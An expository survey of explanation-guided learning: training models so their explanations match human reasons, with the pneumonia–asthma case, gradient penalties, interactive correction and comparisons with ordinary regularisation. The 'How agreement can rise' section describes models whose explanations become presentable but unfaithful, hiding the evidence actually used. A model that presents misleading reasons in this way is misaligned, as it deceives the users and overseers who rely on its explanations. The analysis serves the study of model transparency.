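# Training models to agree with their users' reasons and expectations as a route to explainability

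## What it means to train a model toward its user's agreement

Machine-learning models usually learn from examples that pair an input with a right answer, and training scores only their answers. Since at least 2007, researchers have also tried to score the reasons behind those answers. Some methods compare an explanation of the model's output with the explanation a person would give. Others measure how simply one could describe the model, or how well an observer can predict it. Training then adjusts the model to improve both this score and its accuracy. Much of this work is called explanation-guided learning, and it aims to make models easier for people to understand and check.

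### Why explaining a model does not repair it

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate candidates. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients. Logistic regression, an older method that adds up one weight per feature, scored 0.77. A less accurate system, which wrote its findings as readable rules, then produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

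The pattern was real, because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as dropping the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. They still decided not to use the networks, because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because those women had received aggressive care. The logistic regression model had the asthma fault too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

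Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a generalised additive model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. This kind of model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a physician can inspect each curve in turn. It was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and it showed the asthma effect again, along with similarly suspicious effects for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Seeing the curves did not change the model, so someone still had to edit it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) did this with a physician in *Interpretability, Then What?*, flattening the asthma term so that having asthma no longer moved the predicted risk. They considered the edit cautious because asthma patients' true risk may well be higher than average.

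Hand-editing works here because the curves that explain the model to the physician are the same curves the model adds up to make a prediction. A neural network has no asthma curve to edit, and the usual explanation tools only describe the network after it has been trained. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) says that these tools "cannot correct the problems they reveal". To act on what they show, a developer has to retrain the network with an objective that penalizes it for relying on the unwanted reason.

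*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) argues that the model was not at fault, because its predictions correctly answered a different question from the one its users were asking, and that changing counterintuitive weights by hand covers up the mismatch without resolving it. Caruana (2022) has himself told audiences that the unedited model is right for a health insurer and needs repair only before it guides treatment. I think the objection reveals a limit to any such repair. Removing the asthma effect uses the physicians' knowledge, which was missing from the data, to eliminate a dangerous prediction, but it does not show how asthmatics fare without intensive care.

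### The vocabulary

A *loss* is the number that training minimises. The pneumonia model's loss is large when it predicts a low risk for a patient who died. *Regularisation* adds a penalty for something other than error, usually to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data. A penalty on jagged curves, for instance, would discourage the sudden drop in risk that Caruana and colleagues found past the age of 100, where they had very few patients.

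An *attribution* is a score for each input feature that measures how much it influenced a given output. A negative score for asthma, for example, means that it lowered a patient's predicted risk. A *rationale* is the part of the input that a person marks as the reason for the right answer, as when a physician circles a very high temperature on a chart. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. Ross retells a parable in which a father points out sports cars to his son from a bridge, and the boy then calls an old red Beetle a sports car because all the ones his father had pointed out were red.

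*Plausibility* is how well an explanation matches what a person would give or accept as the reason, and *faithfulness* is how well it reflects what actually drives the model's output. The rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk was faithful but implausible. An explanation of the same model claiming that asthma raised the risk would have been plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on the explanation of a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending.

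Faithfulness and plausibility are easy to confuse. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), the main survey of the field, defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, but its example checks whether a diagnostic model's explanation matches the reasoning of medical experts, which is plausibility. The two can also increase together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them across language models, though the sample was small and its larger models tended to give better explanations generally.

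*Simulatability* is how accurately an observer can predict the model's outputs, with or without an explanation. The observer, or *simulator*, may be a person or a second model. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) gives the example of a short list of rules for stroke risk, which scores high because a reader can work through it by hand. *Local fidelity*, a narrower measure, is how closely a simple model reproduces the trained model's outputs near one input. For example, a straight line might approximate a network's predictions for patients similar to one seventy-year-old.

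### The general objective

Most explanation-aware objectives, meaning losses or rewards that score explanations as well as outputs, are versions of one formula. In slightly adapted notation, Gao and colleagues give it as

$$\min_\theta \; L\big(f_\theta(X),\,Y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(g(f_\theta,X,Y),\,E\big) \;+\; \beta\,\Omega\big(g(f_\theta,X,Y)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable weights $\theta$, $X$ the inputs and $Y$ the right answers, so the first term is the ordinary task loss. The function $g$ extracts an explanation from the model, $E$ is the desired explanation, and $D$ measures the distance between them. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight of that mismatch. The optional last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes complexity, such as the number of features an explanation involves. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

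For the pneumonia model, $g$ could return the attribution of asthma, $E$ could be zero, and $D$ could be the squared difference. Training then balances the accuracy gained from the asthma feature against a penalty that grows with the feature's influence, and a large enough $\lambda$ drives that influence toward zero. The result may still differ from the hand-edited model, because the data also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and the retrained model can recover part of the lost accuracy through features correlated with asthma. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a feature and retraining would shift the remaining curves in their own models in this way.

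A developer who uses the formula has four things to choose.

The explanation function usually has to be differentiable, because training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the explanation. Common choices are input gradients (how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly), attention weights, and Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map over an image. The rest of the method depends on this choice. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez argue in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) that if explanations faithfully describe what a model does, constraining the explanations should change what it does.

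The training target is typically a mask drawn by a person or a set of phrases a person has highlighted, and people differ in what they mark. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) reports that, on movie reviews, one annotator's highlights overlapped with about 70 percent of a second annotator's, while the second's overlapped with only 42 percent of the first's. In four cases, one annotator marked a passage as grounds for a positive verdict and another marked part of the same passage as grounds for a negative one. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) also points out that when the model gets the answer wrong, a loss based on human explanations still pushes it toward the explanation of the right answer, instead of one that accounts for the answer it gave.

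The choice of distance determines which mismatches training penalizes. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, to move a model's attention toward the words in a given explanation. The 2017 gradient penalty applies only to influence from features that a person has marked as irrelevant.

The remaining choice is $\lambda$, which has no effect if it is too small and reduces accuracy on the task if it is too large. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained models at a range of values and kept the one that did best on images where a planted shortcut no longer predicted the label. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a developer who has not yet noticed the shortcut cannot run that test.

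### Three senses of agreement

"User agreement" is not an established term, and the objectives above cover at least three possible meanings. A user and a model agree on *reasons* when the user accepts the model's reasons. They agree on *outputs* when the user would have given the same output. They agree on *what the model will do next* when the user can predict it.

A model can agree with its user in one respect and not in another. A physician who has read the model's rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk can predict how it will affect the next asthmatic's score and still reject the rule. The physician and the model may both rate a feverish ninety-year-old with asthma as high risk, even though the model counted the asthma in the patient's favour. Two physicians can also agree on which features matter but weigh them differently and disagree about whom to admit.

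*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) helps check this division by separating three things a person might grasp: the true boundary between the classes in a task, the boundary the model draws, and the places where the model errs. The paper reviews 32 studies and identifies no behavioural measure of understanding outside these three. A user who can predict the model knows the model's boundary. Agreement on outputs compares that boundary with the user's own beliefs about the task. Acceptance of reasons does not appear in the scheme, which seems right to me, since a user can accept a reason without being able to predict what the model would do with the next case.

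Predictability alone isn't enough either. About 11 percent of the patients in the pneumonia data died, and a model that gave everyone an 11 percent risk would be perfectly predictable but worthless, so the task loss has to stay in the objective.

Training a model toward its user's agreement also requires choosing which user. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to examine a model of loan repayment that gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of them thought the pattern made sense, since such people have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five accepted that reason but still removed the pattern, one on the grounds that the model should not penalize people for having no debt.

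### How agreement can rise

Suppose the physician no longer objects to the explanations after a new round of training. One possibility is that the model has changed so that asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, and the explanations accurately reflect this.

A lower penalty can also mean that only the explanation has changed. Any explanation function gives a partial view of a network, so training can reduce the penalty by changing that view while the output still depends on the same evidence. Dembinsky and colleagues planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing and compared several training objectives. Those that acted directly on attributions raised the plausibility score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut stopped working. Using masks to alter the background of the training images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

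*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes how this kind of gap can arise even in a model built to be transparent. One component selects words from a text, and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The selector can determine the class from one phrase, then pass along a more presentable phrase that leads the classifier to the same result. The selected words are the classifier's only input, but they don't show how the model reached its decision.

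The remaining possibility is that the user has changed. In their paper on faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because they would trust its answers when the highlights looked sensible, but they would learn nothing true about how it works.

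Whether users understand a model depends on whether their beliefs about what drives it are true, and a practical test is to have them predict its outputs on new cases. If training has changed the model, a user can pass this test without learning anything. The physician always expected that asthma would not lower a patient's predicted risk, and that expectation is now correct. If only the explanation has changed, the physician will mispredict the next patient with asthma, and do so more confidently. Persuading the user can improve understanding if the explanation is faithful. A faithful rule let the doctors on the original project work out that the asthma pattern was real, so they understood the model better, though they still refused to use it. A user persuaded by a well-phrased but unfaithful explanation understands the model no better and is easier to mislead.

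### Where the idea came from

The method began as a way to save labour. Zaidan and colleagues wanted to train text classifiers on fewer examples, so one of them went through 1,800 movie reviews and highlighted the phrases that justified each verdict. They then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and required the classifier to be less certain about each copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent. For most annotators in their timing study, marking phrases roughly doubled the time per review. Zaidan and colleagues used the highlighted phrases to change the training examples and did not extract explanations from the classifier, so their method is closer to the altered images in Dembinsky and colleagues' comparison than to the attribution penalties. In 2017, Ross and colleagues moved to penalising a neural network's own explanations,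 and a year later Ross's thesis called the general strategy "explanation regularization". With language models, researchers can now train on explanations that the model writes itself, and by 2026 they were rewarding such explanations for how well they let a simulator predict the model's behaviour.

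## Matching the model's reasons to the user's

Users can most easily correct a model by saying what should not count. For example, a physician who cannot say how much age should count relative to temperature can still say that a history of asthma should not count in a patient's favour. Ross and colleagues' 2017 method uses such corrections. The user marks features as irrelevant, and training penalizes the network whenever a small change in one of them would change its output. Later methods mostly follow this approach but change how they measure a feature's influence or how the user supplies the correction.

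### The gradient penalty

The user's marks form a table, $A$, with one row per training example and one column per feature. An entry is 1 if the feature should have no bearing on that example, and 0 otherwise. Because every example has its own row, a user can mark the top-left corner of one photograph and the bottom-right corner of another. The loss is

$$L=\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

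Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The first sum is the ordinary task loss, and the last discourages large weights. The middle sum is the explanation penalty. It takes the input gradient of the log-probabilities, keeps only the entries the user marked, and squares them.

Ross and colleagues decided against the alternative of rewarding large gradients on the relevant features. Examples often lie far from the boundary between classes, where even a relevant feature should have a small gradient, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

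A simple pneumonia model might add up weighted features and convert the total into a probability of death, $p$. If the weight on asthma is $w$, the gradient inside the penalty is $w(1-2p)$. For a patient with a 10 percent risk and an asthma weight of −1, the gradient is −0.8, so the penalty is its square, 0.64. Halving the weight cuts the penalty to roughly a quarter. The gradient of the probability itself would be only −0.09 for this patient, because a confident prediction barely moves when one input changes slightly. This may be why penalizing log-probabilities worked best in practice. However, the penalty also vanishes when $p$ is one half, so a network can reduce it by becoming less certain about everything. In the 2017 experiments, networks trained with too large a $\lambda_1$ did no better than guessing.

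Training on the penalty requires its derivative with respect to each weight in the network. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input features, so training needs a second derivative, taken once with respect to a feature and once with respect to a weight. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, point out that every component of the network must then be twice differentiable, and that even the simplest gradient penalties more than double the memory needed for each batch of examples.

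The best-known test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues put a small grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, so every 3 had the same grey. In the test images, the shade was random. Their network scored 96 percent in testing on digits without squares. When they trained the same architecture on the images with squares, it scored 99.6 percent in training but 55 percent in testing. They then marked the squares as irrelevant and trained again, and test accuracy returned to the level reached without squares.

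They got a similar result after adding measurements of iris flowers to a table of breast-cancer measurements. A network trained without the penalty scored 92 percent, but only 81 percent when they removed the flower columns from the test data. A network trained with the penalty was almost equally accurate with or without those columns.

Both experiments suit the method well because the shortcut occupies its own pixels or columns, and the researchers know exactly where it is and can mark it in every example. Marking every example was unnecessary, at least in a simpler case. A network could classify tiny colour images by either their corners or their top row, and it always learned to use the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5 percent of the data, made it switch to the top row. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

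### Searching for other reasons without a mask

Users cannot mark a shortcut they have not noticed, so Ross and colleagues build the mask from the trained models' gradients. They first train a network without an explanation penalty and record the features with the largest gradients for each example (often those with gradients at least two-thirds as large as the maximum). They mark these features as irrelevant and train a second network. They add that network's strongest features to the mask, train a third, and continue until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then reviews the models and picks the one with the best reasons.

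On the cancer data, the first network relied heavily on the iris measurements, and later networks did worse on the training data but better on the test data. On the decoy digits, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained on ordinary digits, but by the end of the sequence some predictions depended on the grey squares again.

The procedure steers each new model away from whatever the previous models relied on most, whether that was good or bad. It helped here because the first network learned the shortcut. If that network had relied on the digit, the procedure would have pushed the second toward the grey square. Accuracy on held-out data cannot show which model to keep if those data contain the same shortcut, so the method still depends on a user who can recognise a good reason. However, comparing a handful of models takes the user far less work than marking thousands of images.

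### Reasons that a single pixel cannot express

A gradient penalty treats features one at a time, so it is hard to apply when the wrong reason and the right one share pixels. Rieger and colleagues built such a case by giving each digit in MNIST its own colour and inverting the colours in the test images. Masking the coloured pixels would also mask the digit.

Their solution uses contextual decomposition, an attribution method that scores a group of features together. At each layer of the network, it splits the signal into the chosen group's contribution, $\beta$, and a remainder, $\gamma$. It carries both to the final layer, where they add up to the network's raw output. Since $\beta$ covers the whole group, it includes interactions between features that scoring each one separately would miss. The explanation penalty is the absolute difference between $\beta$, converted to a probability,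 and the value the user wants it to have.

For the coloured digits, Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of single pixels, because a single pixel can reveal a digit's colour but not its shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2 percent to 31 percent, while the 2017 gradient penalty left it at 0.2 percent. An accuracy of 31 percent is still low for a task that becomes trivial when the images are converted to grey, but it shows that a penalty can discourage a model from using one kind of evidence without discouraging it from using another kind in the same pixels.

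They also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch, and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could use the patch as a sign that a lesion was harmless. Penalizing the network for relying on the patches raised its score on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89, on the same scale as the pneumonia models' scores. Leaving the patched images out of training instead gave 0.88. So the explanation penalty adds very little when a developer can identify the contaminated examples and do without them.

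Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, address the case where a user has no view on which features should matter but does have one on what a sensible explanation looks like. For example, a doctor might want a risk score that depends on only a few lab tests, without minding which ones. Erion and colleagues express such preferences as *attribution priors*, which penalize the overall pattern of attributions without setting a target for any single feature.

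For images, they penalize differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\Omega_{\text{pixel}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}\big|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big|+\big|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1}-\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big|$$

where $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of image $\ell$. For medical records, they reward a high Gini coefficient, the measure that economists use for income inequality, so that a few features hold most of the influence. A third prior asks related genes to have similar attributions.

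They also replace the plain gradient, which can be zero for an important feature if the network's response has levelled off. Their attribution method, *expected gradients*, is

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\Big[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\Big]$$

The method draws another training example $x'$ at random, takes a random point on the line between $x'$ and $x$, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the two examples in feature $i$. When averaged over many draws, the attributions of all features add up to the model's output for $x$ minus its average output. During training, one draw per example is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

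On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the smoothness prior lowered test accuracy from 93 to 85 percent, but it made the network more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one on images with heavy added noise. A weaker penalty lowered accuracy by only half a point but made the network only slightly more robust. The researchers had to rescale the attributions before penalizing them, because a network could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every attribution toward zero without changing its predictions.

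The gene prior gives the clearest sign that the content of a user's knowledge matters. Erion and colleagues used a published map of which genes interact to help predict how leukaemia patients' cells would respond to drugs. Over ten retrainings, this prior significantly improved predictions, while a scrambled map with the same number of connections did not. The genes that mattered most to the network also belonged to more than 150 known biological pathways, compared with two for an ordinary network. The pathway count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a penalty that spreads credit among related genes will produce more pathways almost automatically.

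The two groups disagree about whether contextual decomposition or expected gradients needs fewer computing resources. Rieger and colleagues reported that contextual decomposition avoids second derivatives, and that expected gradients were too slow to run on the skin images. Erion and colleagues reran the skin experiment and found that expected gradients were faster and used less memory when both methods trained the whole network. They attribute the earlier result to the fact that Rieger and colleagues had frozen the early layers and computed their outputs beforehand. Erion and colleagues accept that contextual decomposition will probably need fewer resources if a user cares about a few groups of features and retrains only part of the network.

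### Correcting the model while it learns

All of these methods need the user's wishes before training starts, but people often discover what they object to only when they see it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) reviews systems in which explanations also let users control the model, because someone who understands a prediction can respond to it. One such system is CAIPI, which *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) credits to Teso and Kersting. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) develops it further under the name *explanatory interactive learning*.

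The system picks an example, often one where the model's confidence is low, and shows the user the model's prediction together with an explanation. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the correct label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the user points out the parts that should not have influenced the prediction. The system adds the correction to its training data, retrains the model and picks another example.

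A correction can become a mask for the gradient penalty or a set of new examples. To make the examples, the system copies the input several times, replaces the irrelevant part with random values, and keeps the label. A model that relied on that part will get some of the copies wrong. Zaidan and colleagues did the reverse with movie reviews, removing good reasons instead of bad ones. Adding examples also works with models that have no gradients, such as decision trees.

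Schramowski and colleagues used pictures of clothing with decoy squares in the corners to compare training on altered images with using a gradient penalty. Without corrections, test accuracy was 48 percent. Adding one altered copy per training image raised it to 82 percent, and adding three raised it to 85 percent, the same as with the gradient penalty. A program simulated the user and identified every irrelevant pixel. The two methods may not perform equally well on other shortcuts, since altered images did better in Dembinsky and colleagues' comparison.

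Their main study was on Cercospora leaf spot, a disease of sugar beet. The researchers cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on a nutrient jelly called agar, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than the eye can see. A network distinguished healthy from infected discs with 99 percent accuracy, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible symptoms. Heat maps showed that the network identified infected discs mainly from the agar, which reflected light differently under diseased tissue.

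A plant physiologist examined the explanations and judged the background to be always a wrong reason. The researchers therefore made a mask of the leaf tissue in each image and penalized gradients outside it. They applied the penalty at the network's last convolutional layer, where each unit responds to a patch of the image instead of a single pixel. Accuracy fell to 95 percent, and the heat maps now highlighted the tissue, often the leaf spots.

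The researchers had no test images without the agar clue, so they filled in the background with a uniform colour. When they used the average colour of the training images, the original network fell to 50 percent, which is chance, and the corrected one scored 82 percent. When they used the average colour of the background alone, the original scored 81 percent and the corrected one 87 percent. The size of the corrected network's advantage therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of colour. On ordinary colour photographs of the same leaves, no setting of the penalty completely stopped the network from using the background. The researchers suggest that ordinary photographs lack the wavelengths that best reveal the disease in the tissue, which would leave the network with too little other information to use.

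The study is less interactive than its name suggests, because the expert gave one general rule and a program applied it to every image. Most busy experts would probably want to work this way, but the study doesn't show how many rounds of individual corrections a model would need. Schramowski and colleagues also list this question as unresolved.

### Teaching the explanation as a second answer

In *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018) match the user's reasons more literally. They attach a person's explanation to each training example and train a model to output the explanation along with the label.

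The simplest version treats every combination of label and explanation as its own class. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) compare this to training a new loan officer, who sees past applications along with the supervisor's decisions and reasons. The model would treat "reject, insufficient salary" and "reject, too much existing debt" as separate classes. After it picks one, a decoding step splits the answer into a decision and a reason. Any classification algorithm can learn this way, and the explanations always use the supervisor's vocabulary.

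This training does not require the decision to depend on the reason. A network could reject applicants because of their postcode and output "insufficient salary" because that reason usually accompanies similar applications. Codella and colleagues state that their method "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model" and tries to replicate the reasoning of a human expert instead. Hind and colleagues list it as an advantage that a company can offer such explanations without exposing its algorithm, but this also makes the explanations of little use for checking the algorithm.

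Explanations like these can still help with a single case. An officer who reads "insufficient salary" can look up the salary and judge whether the decision is sound. But the officer can't infer from that reason how the model will treat the next applicant, because it may not have influenced the decision.

The evidence that the extra training improves accuracy is modest. Codella and colleagues used about 10,000 photographs that people had rated for beauty, and treated the ratings of eleven narrower attributes as explanations. An ordinary network put 41 percent of test photographs in the correct third of the beauty scale, and a network that learned both kinds of rating reached 47 percent. Their best method compared each photograph with similar ones from the training set. It scored 53 percent with the explanations and 51 percent without them, a difference of about 15 photographs out of 1,000.

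### What limits the target

Zaidan and colleagues' annotators needed considerable extra time to give their reasons, although Codella and colleagues cite later studies in which experts often needed no extra time. Software can do some of the marking. Rieger and colleagues found the coloured patches in the skin images with a program that looked for regions unlike typical Caucasian skin. They noticed that the penalty seemed to work less well for patches close to that skin colour, and a rule like this would need rethinking for patients with darker skin.

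Masks are also crude. A mask that labels the background irrelevant excludes the agar, but it does not separate symptoms from scratches on a leaf, so the network can still rely on scratches or any other shortcut the mask does not exclude.

Even a careful rationale may be the wrong thing to imitate closely. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) studied a reading task in which a model judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. People had highlighted the sentences needed to decide. A classifier that scored 68 percent on full passages scored 74 percent when it saw only the highlighted text, so the highlights contained useful information.

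Carton and colleagues then trained a two-part model: one component selects words, and the other classifies the text from that selection. Training the selector to match the human highlights word for word gave 67 percent, slightly worse than ignoring the highlights altogether, apparently because this objective counts every mismatch equally. Deleting about 40 percent of the words in the human highlights eliminated their benefit, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. The researchers therefore penalized missed words more heavily than surplus ones and made the selector choose whole sentences. They also let the classifier see the full passage, with the selected parts flagged. The best of 72 variants scored 71 percent.

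That model also overlapped more with the human highlights than the one trained to match them word for word, and it recovered 78 percent of the highlighted words instead of 53. The finding is therefore that a loss that treats all disagreements with the user alike can be a poor way to learn from human reasons, not that those reasons do not help. The improvement also has a drawback, because a classifier that sees the whole passage may use words outside the selection, so the selection no longer shows for certain what the answer depends on. On two other datasets, the gains were about one point and less than half a point, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

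About a quarter of the human highlights in the reading task led the classifier to a wrong answer when they were its only input. Some highlights leave out what a reader already knows or has just read. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros., and the highlights omitted the sentence saying that the company belongs to the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group. Carton and colleagues tried training only on highlights that were sufficient on their own, but this did not improve accuracy on any of the three datasets and reduced it on two.

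Users can also be wrong about which reasons will get them what they want. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 47 percent of black defendants and 22 percent of white ones. Hiding race from the network, which is the correction many people would try first, barely helped, with rates of 44 and 23 percent. The researchers then used their penalty to make race and its interactions with other features count for more, reasoning that features such as age are distributed differently in the two groups. The rates fell to 39 and 20 percent, and overall accuracy stayed about the same.

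## How explanation penalties compare with ordinary regularisation

An explanation penalty discourages a network from using evidence that a user has marked as irrelevant. It also tends to make the network smoother or less confident, as do many penalties that use no human input. If the smoothing alone accounts for a better test score, the improvement did not require the user's marks.

### The ordinary penalties

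The most common penalty is *weight decay*, or L2 regularisation, which adds $\lambda\sum_i w_i^2$ to the task loss, where the $w_i$ are the model's weights. Qasim and Javed (2026) explain the name in *Adaptive Norm-Based Regularization for Neural Networks*. At each step of size $\eta$, training multiplies every weight by $1-2\eta\lambda$ and then makes its usual update, so the weights shrink but rarely reach zero.

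An L1 penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$ instead. It pulls small weights toward zero as hard as large ones, so many weights end at exactly zero and the model drops those features. L1 can be unstable when features are strongly correlated, because it may keep either of two near-duplicates, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. L2 divides the weight between the two. The *elastic net* adds both penalties to get some zero weights without the instability.

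An input-gradient penalty acts on the model's output rather than its weights. Ross and colleagues point out that their loss would simply discourage the network from responding strongly to any input if a user marked every feature of every example as irrelevant. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that discouraging such responses can improve accuracy on new data.

### Penalties as prior beliefs

Each penalty also has a reading as a belief about models that someone holds before seeing the labels. Suppose $P(\theta)$ is the probability they assign in advance to a set of weights $\theta$. Once the data are in, the most probable weights are those that minimise

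$$-\log P(Y\mid X,\theta)\;-\;\log P(\theta)$$

For a classifier, the first term is the ordinary task loss and the second is the penalty. A Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2$ gives weight decay with $\lambda=1/(2\sigma^2)$, so a large $\lambda$ corresponds to a strong belief that the weights are small. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails, gives an L1 penalty. It suits someone who expects a few features to matter a lot and the rest hardly at all.

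On this reading, a user who marks a feature as irrelevant believes that models which respond to it are improbable, and $\lambda$ measures how sure the user is. The belief is about how the model behaves at particular inputs. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) stresses this difference from weight decay, which limits the weights in the same way whatever the training inputs are.

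They also work out how much data such a belief can save. Ruling out models that violate the user's constraint leaves fewer candidates, so chance patterns in the sample do less damage, although a mistaken constraint may rule out the best model too. One of their theorems covers linear models with $n$ labelled examples, inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a weight vector no longer than $B$. The usual bound on the term that measures overfitting is $B/\sqrt n$. If the user can specify the direction of the weight vector to within an angle $\tau$, the bound becomes

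$$\frac{B}{\sqrt n}\left(p\,\sin\tau+\frac{1-p}{2}\right),\qquad p=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

where erf is the standard error function. With 100 features and an angle of 6 degrees, the bracket comes to about 0.22. Getting the same reduction from data alone would take roughly twenty times as many labelled examples.

The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data. Shortcuts cause harm when the source changes, so the theorem does not explain why marking a grey square or a coloured patch helps.

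### A shortcut that weight decay keeps

A logistic model with two features is enough to show the difference. Its predicted probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with logit $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Feature 1 is a good reason for the answer. Feature 2 is a shortcut that equals feature 1 in every training example, so the task loss depends only on the sum $w_1+w_2$. Weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) therefore fit the training data equally well.

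| Weights | L2 penalty | L1 penalty | Penalty on feature 2 | Probability at (1, 1) | Probability at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The explanation penalty on feature 2, the shortcut, is the squared gradient of the logit with respect to that feature, which here is $w_2^2$. Weight decay favours the weights (1, 1), which give a model that takes half its evidence from the shortcut. The L1 penalty is the same for (1, 1) and (2, 0). Only the explanation penalty favours (2, 0), which still classifies the test input (1, −1) correctly even though the shortcut contradicts the real feature there.

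Ordinary penalties do worse if the shortcut has larger values than the other feature. Suppose feature 2, the shortcut, is always three times feature 1. Among the models with the same training predictions, weight decay then favours the weights (0.2, 0.6), and the shortcut supplies nine tenths of the logit. An L1 penalty puts all the weight on the shortcut, because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect.

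The explanation penalty does better only because the user marked the right feature. If the user had marked feature 1 by mistake, training would favour the weights (0, 2), and the probability at (1, −1) would be 0.119. Marking both features gives the penalty $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is weight decay again. Marking one of them at random at each training step gives, on average, weight decay at half strength.

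In a linear model, the gradient of the logit with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. The explanation penalty is therefore weight decay with a separate strength for each feature, which statisticians call weighted ridge, and a developer can apply it without computing an explanation. But *Learning Credible Models* (2017) found that, on synthetic data with correlated features, weighted ridge matched an expert's knowledge poorly because it spread weight over too many features. A penalty designed around the features the expert had marked did better.

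### Why deep networks are different

In a deep network, no single weight measures a feature's influence, because a pixel affects the output through many paths. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the image, so a developer cannot shrink the weights for one corner without shrinking them for the centre. A feature may also matter in one context and not in another, which is why Ross and colleagues use a separate mask for each example. Their penalty constrains how the output responds to the input at each training example, rather than constraining the weights directly.

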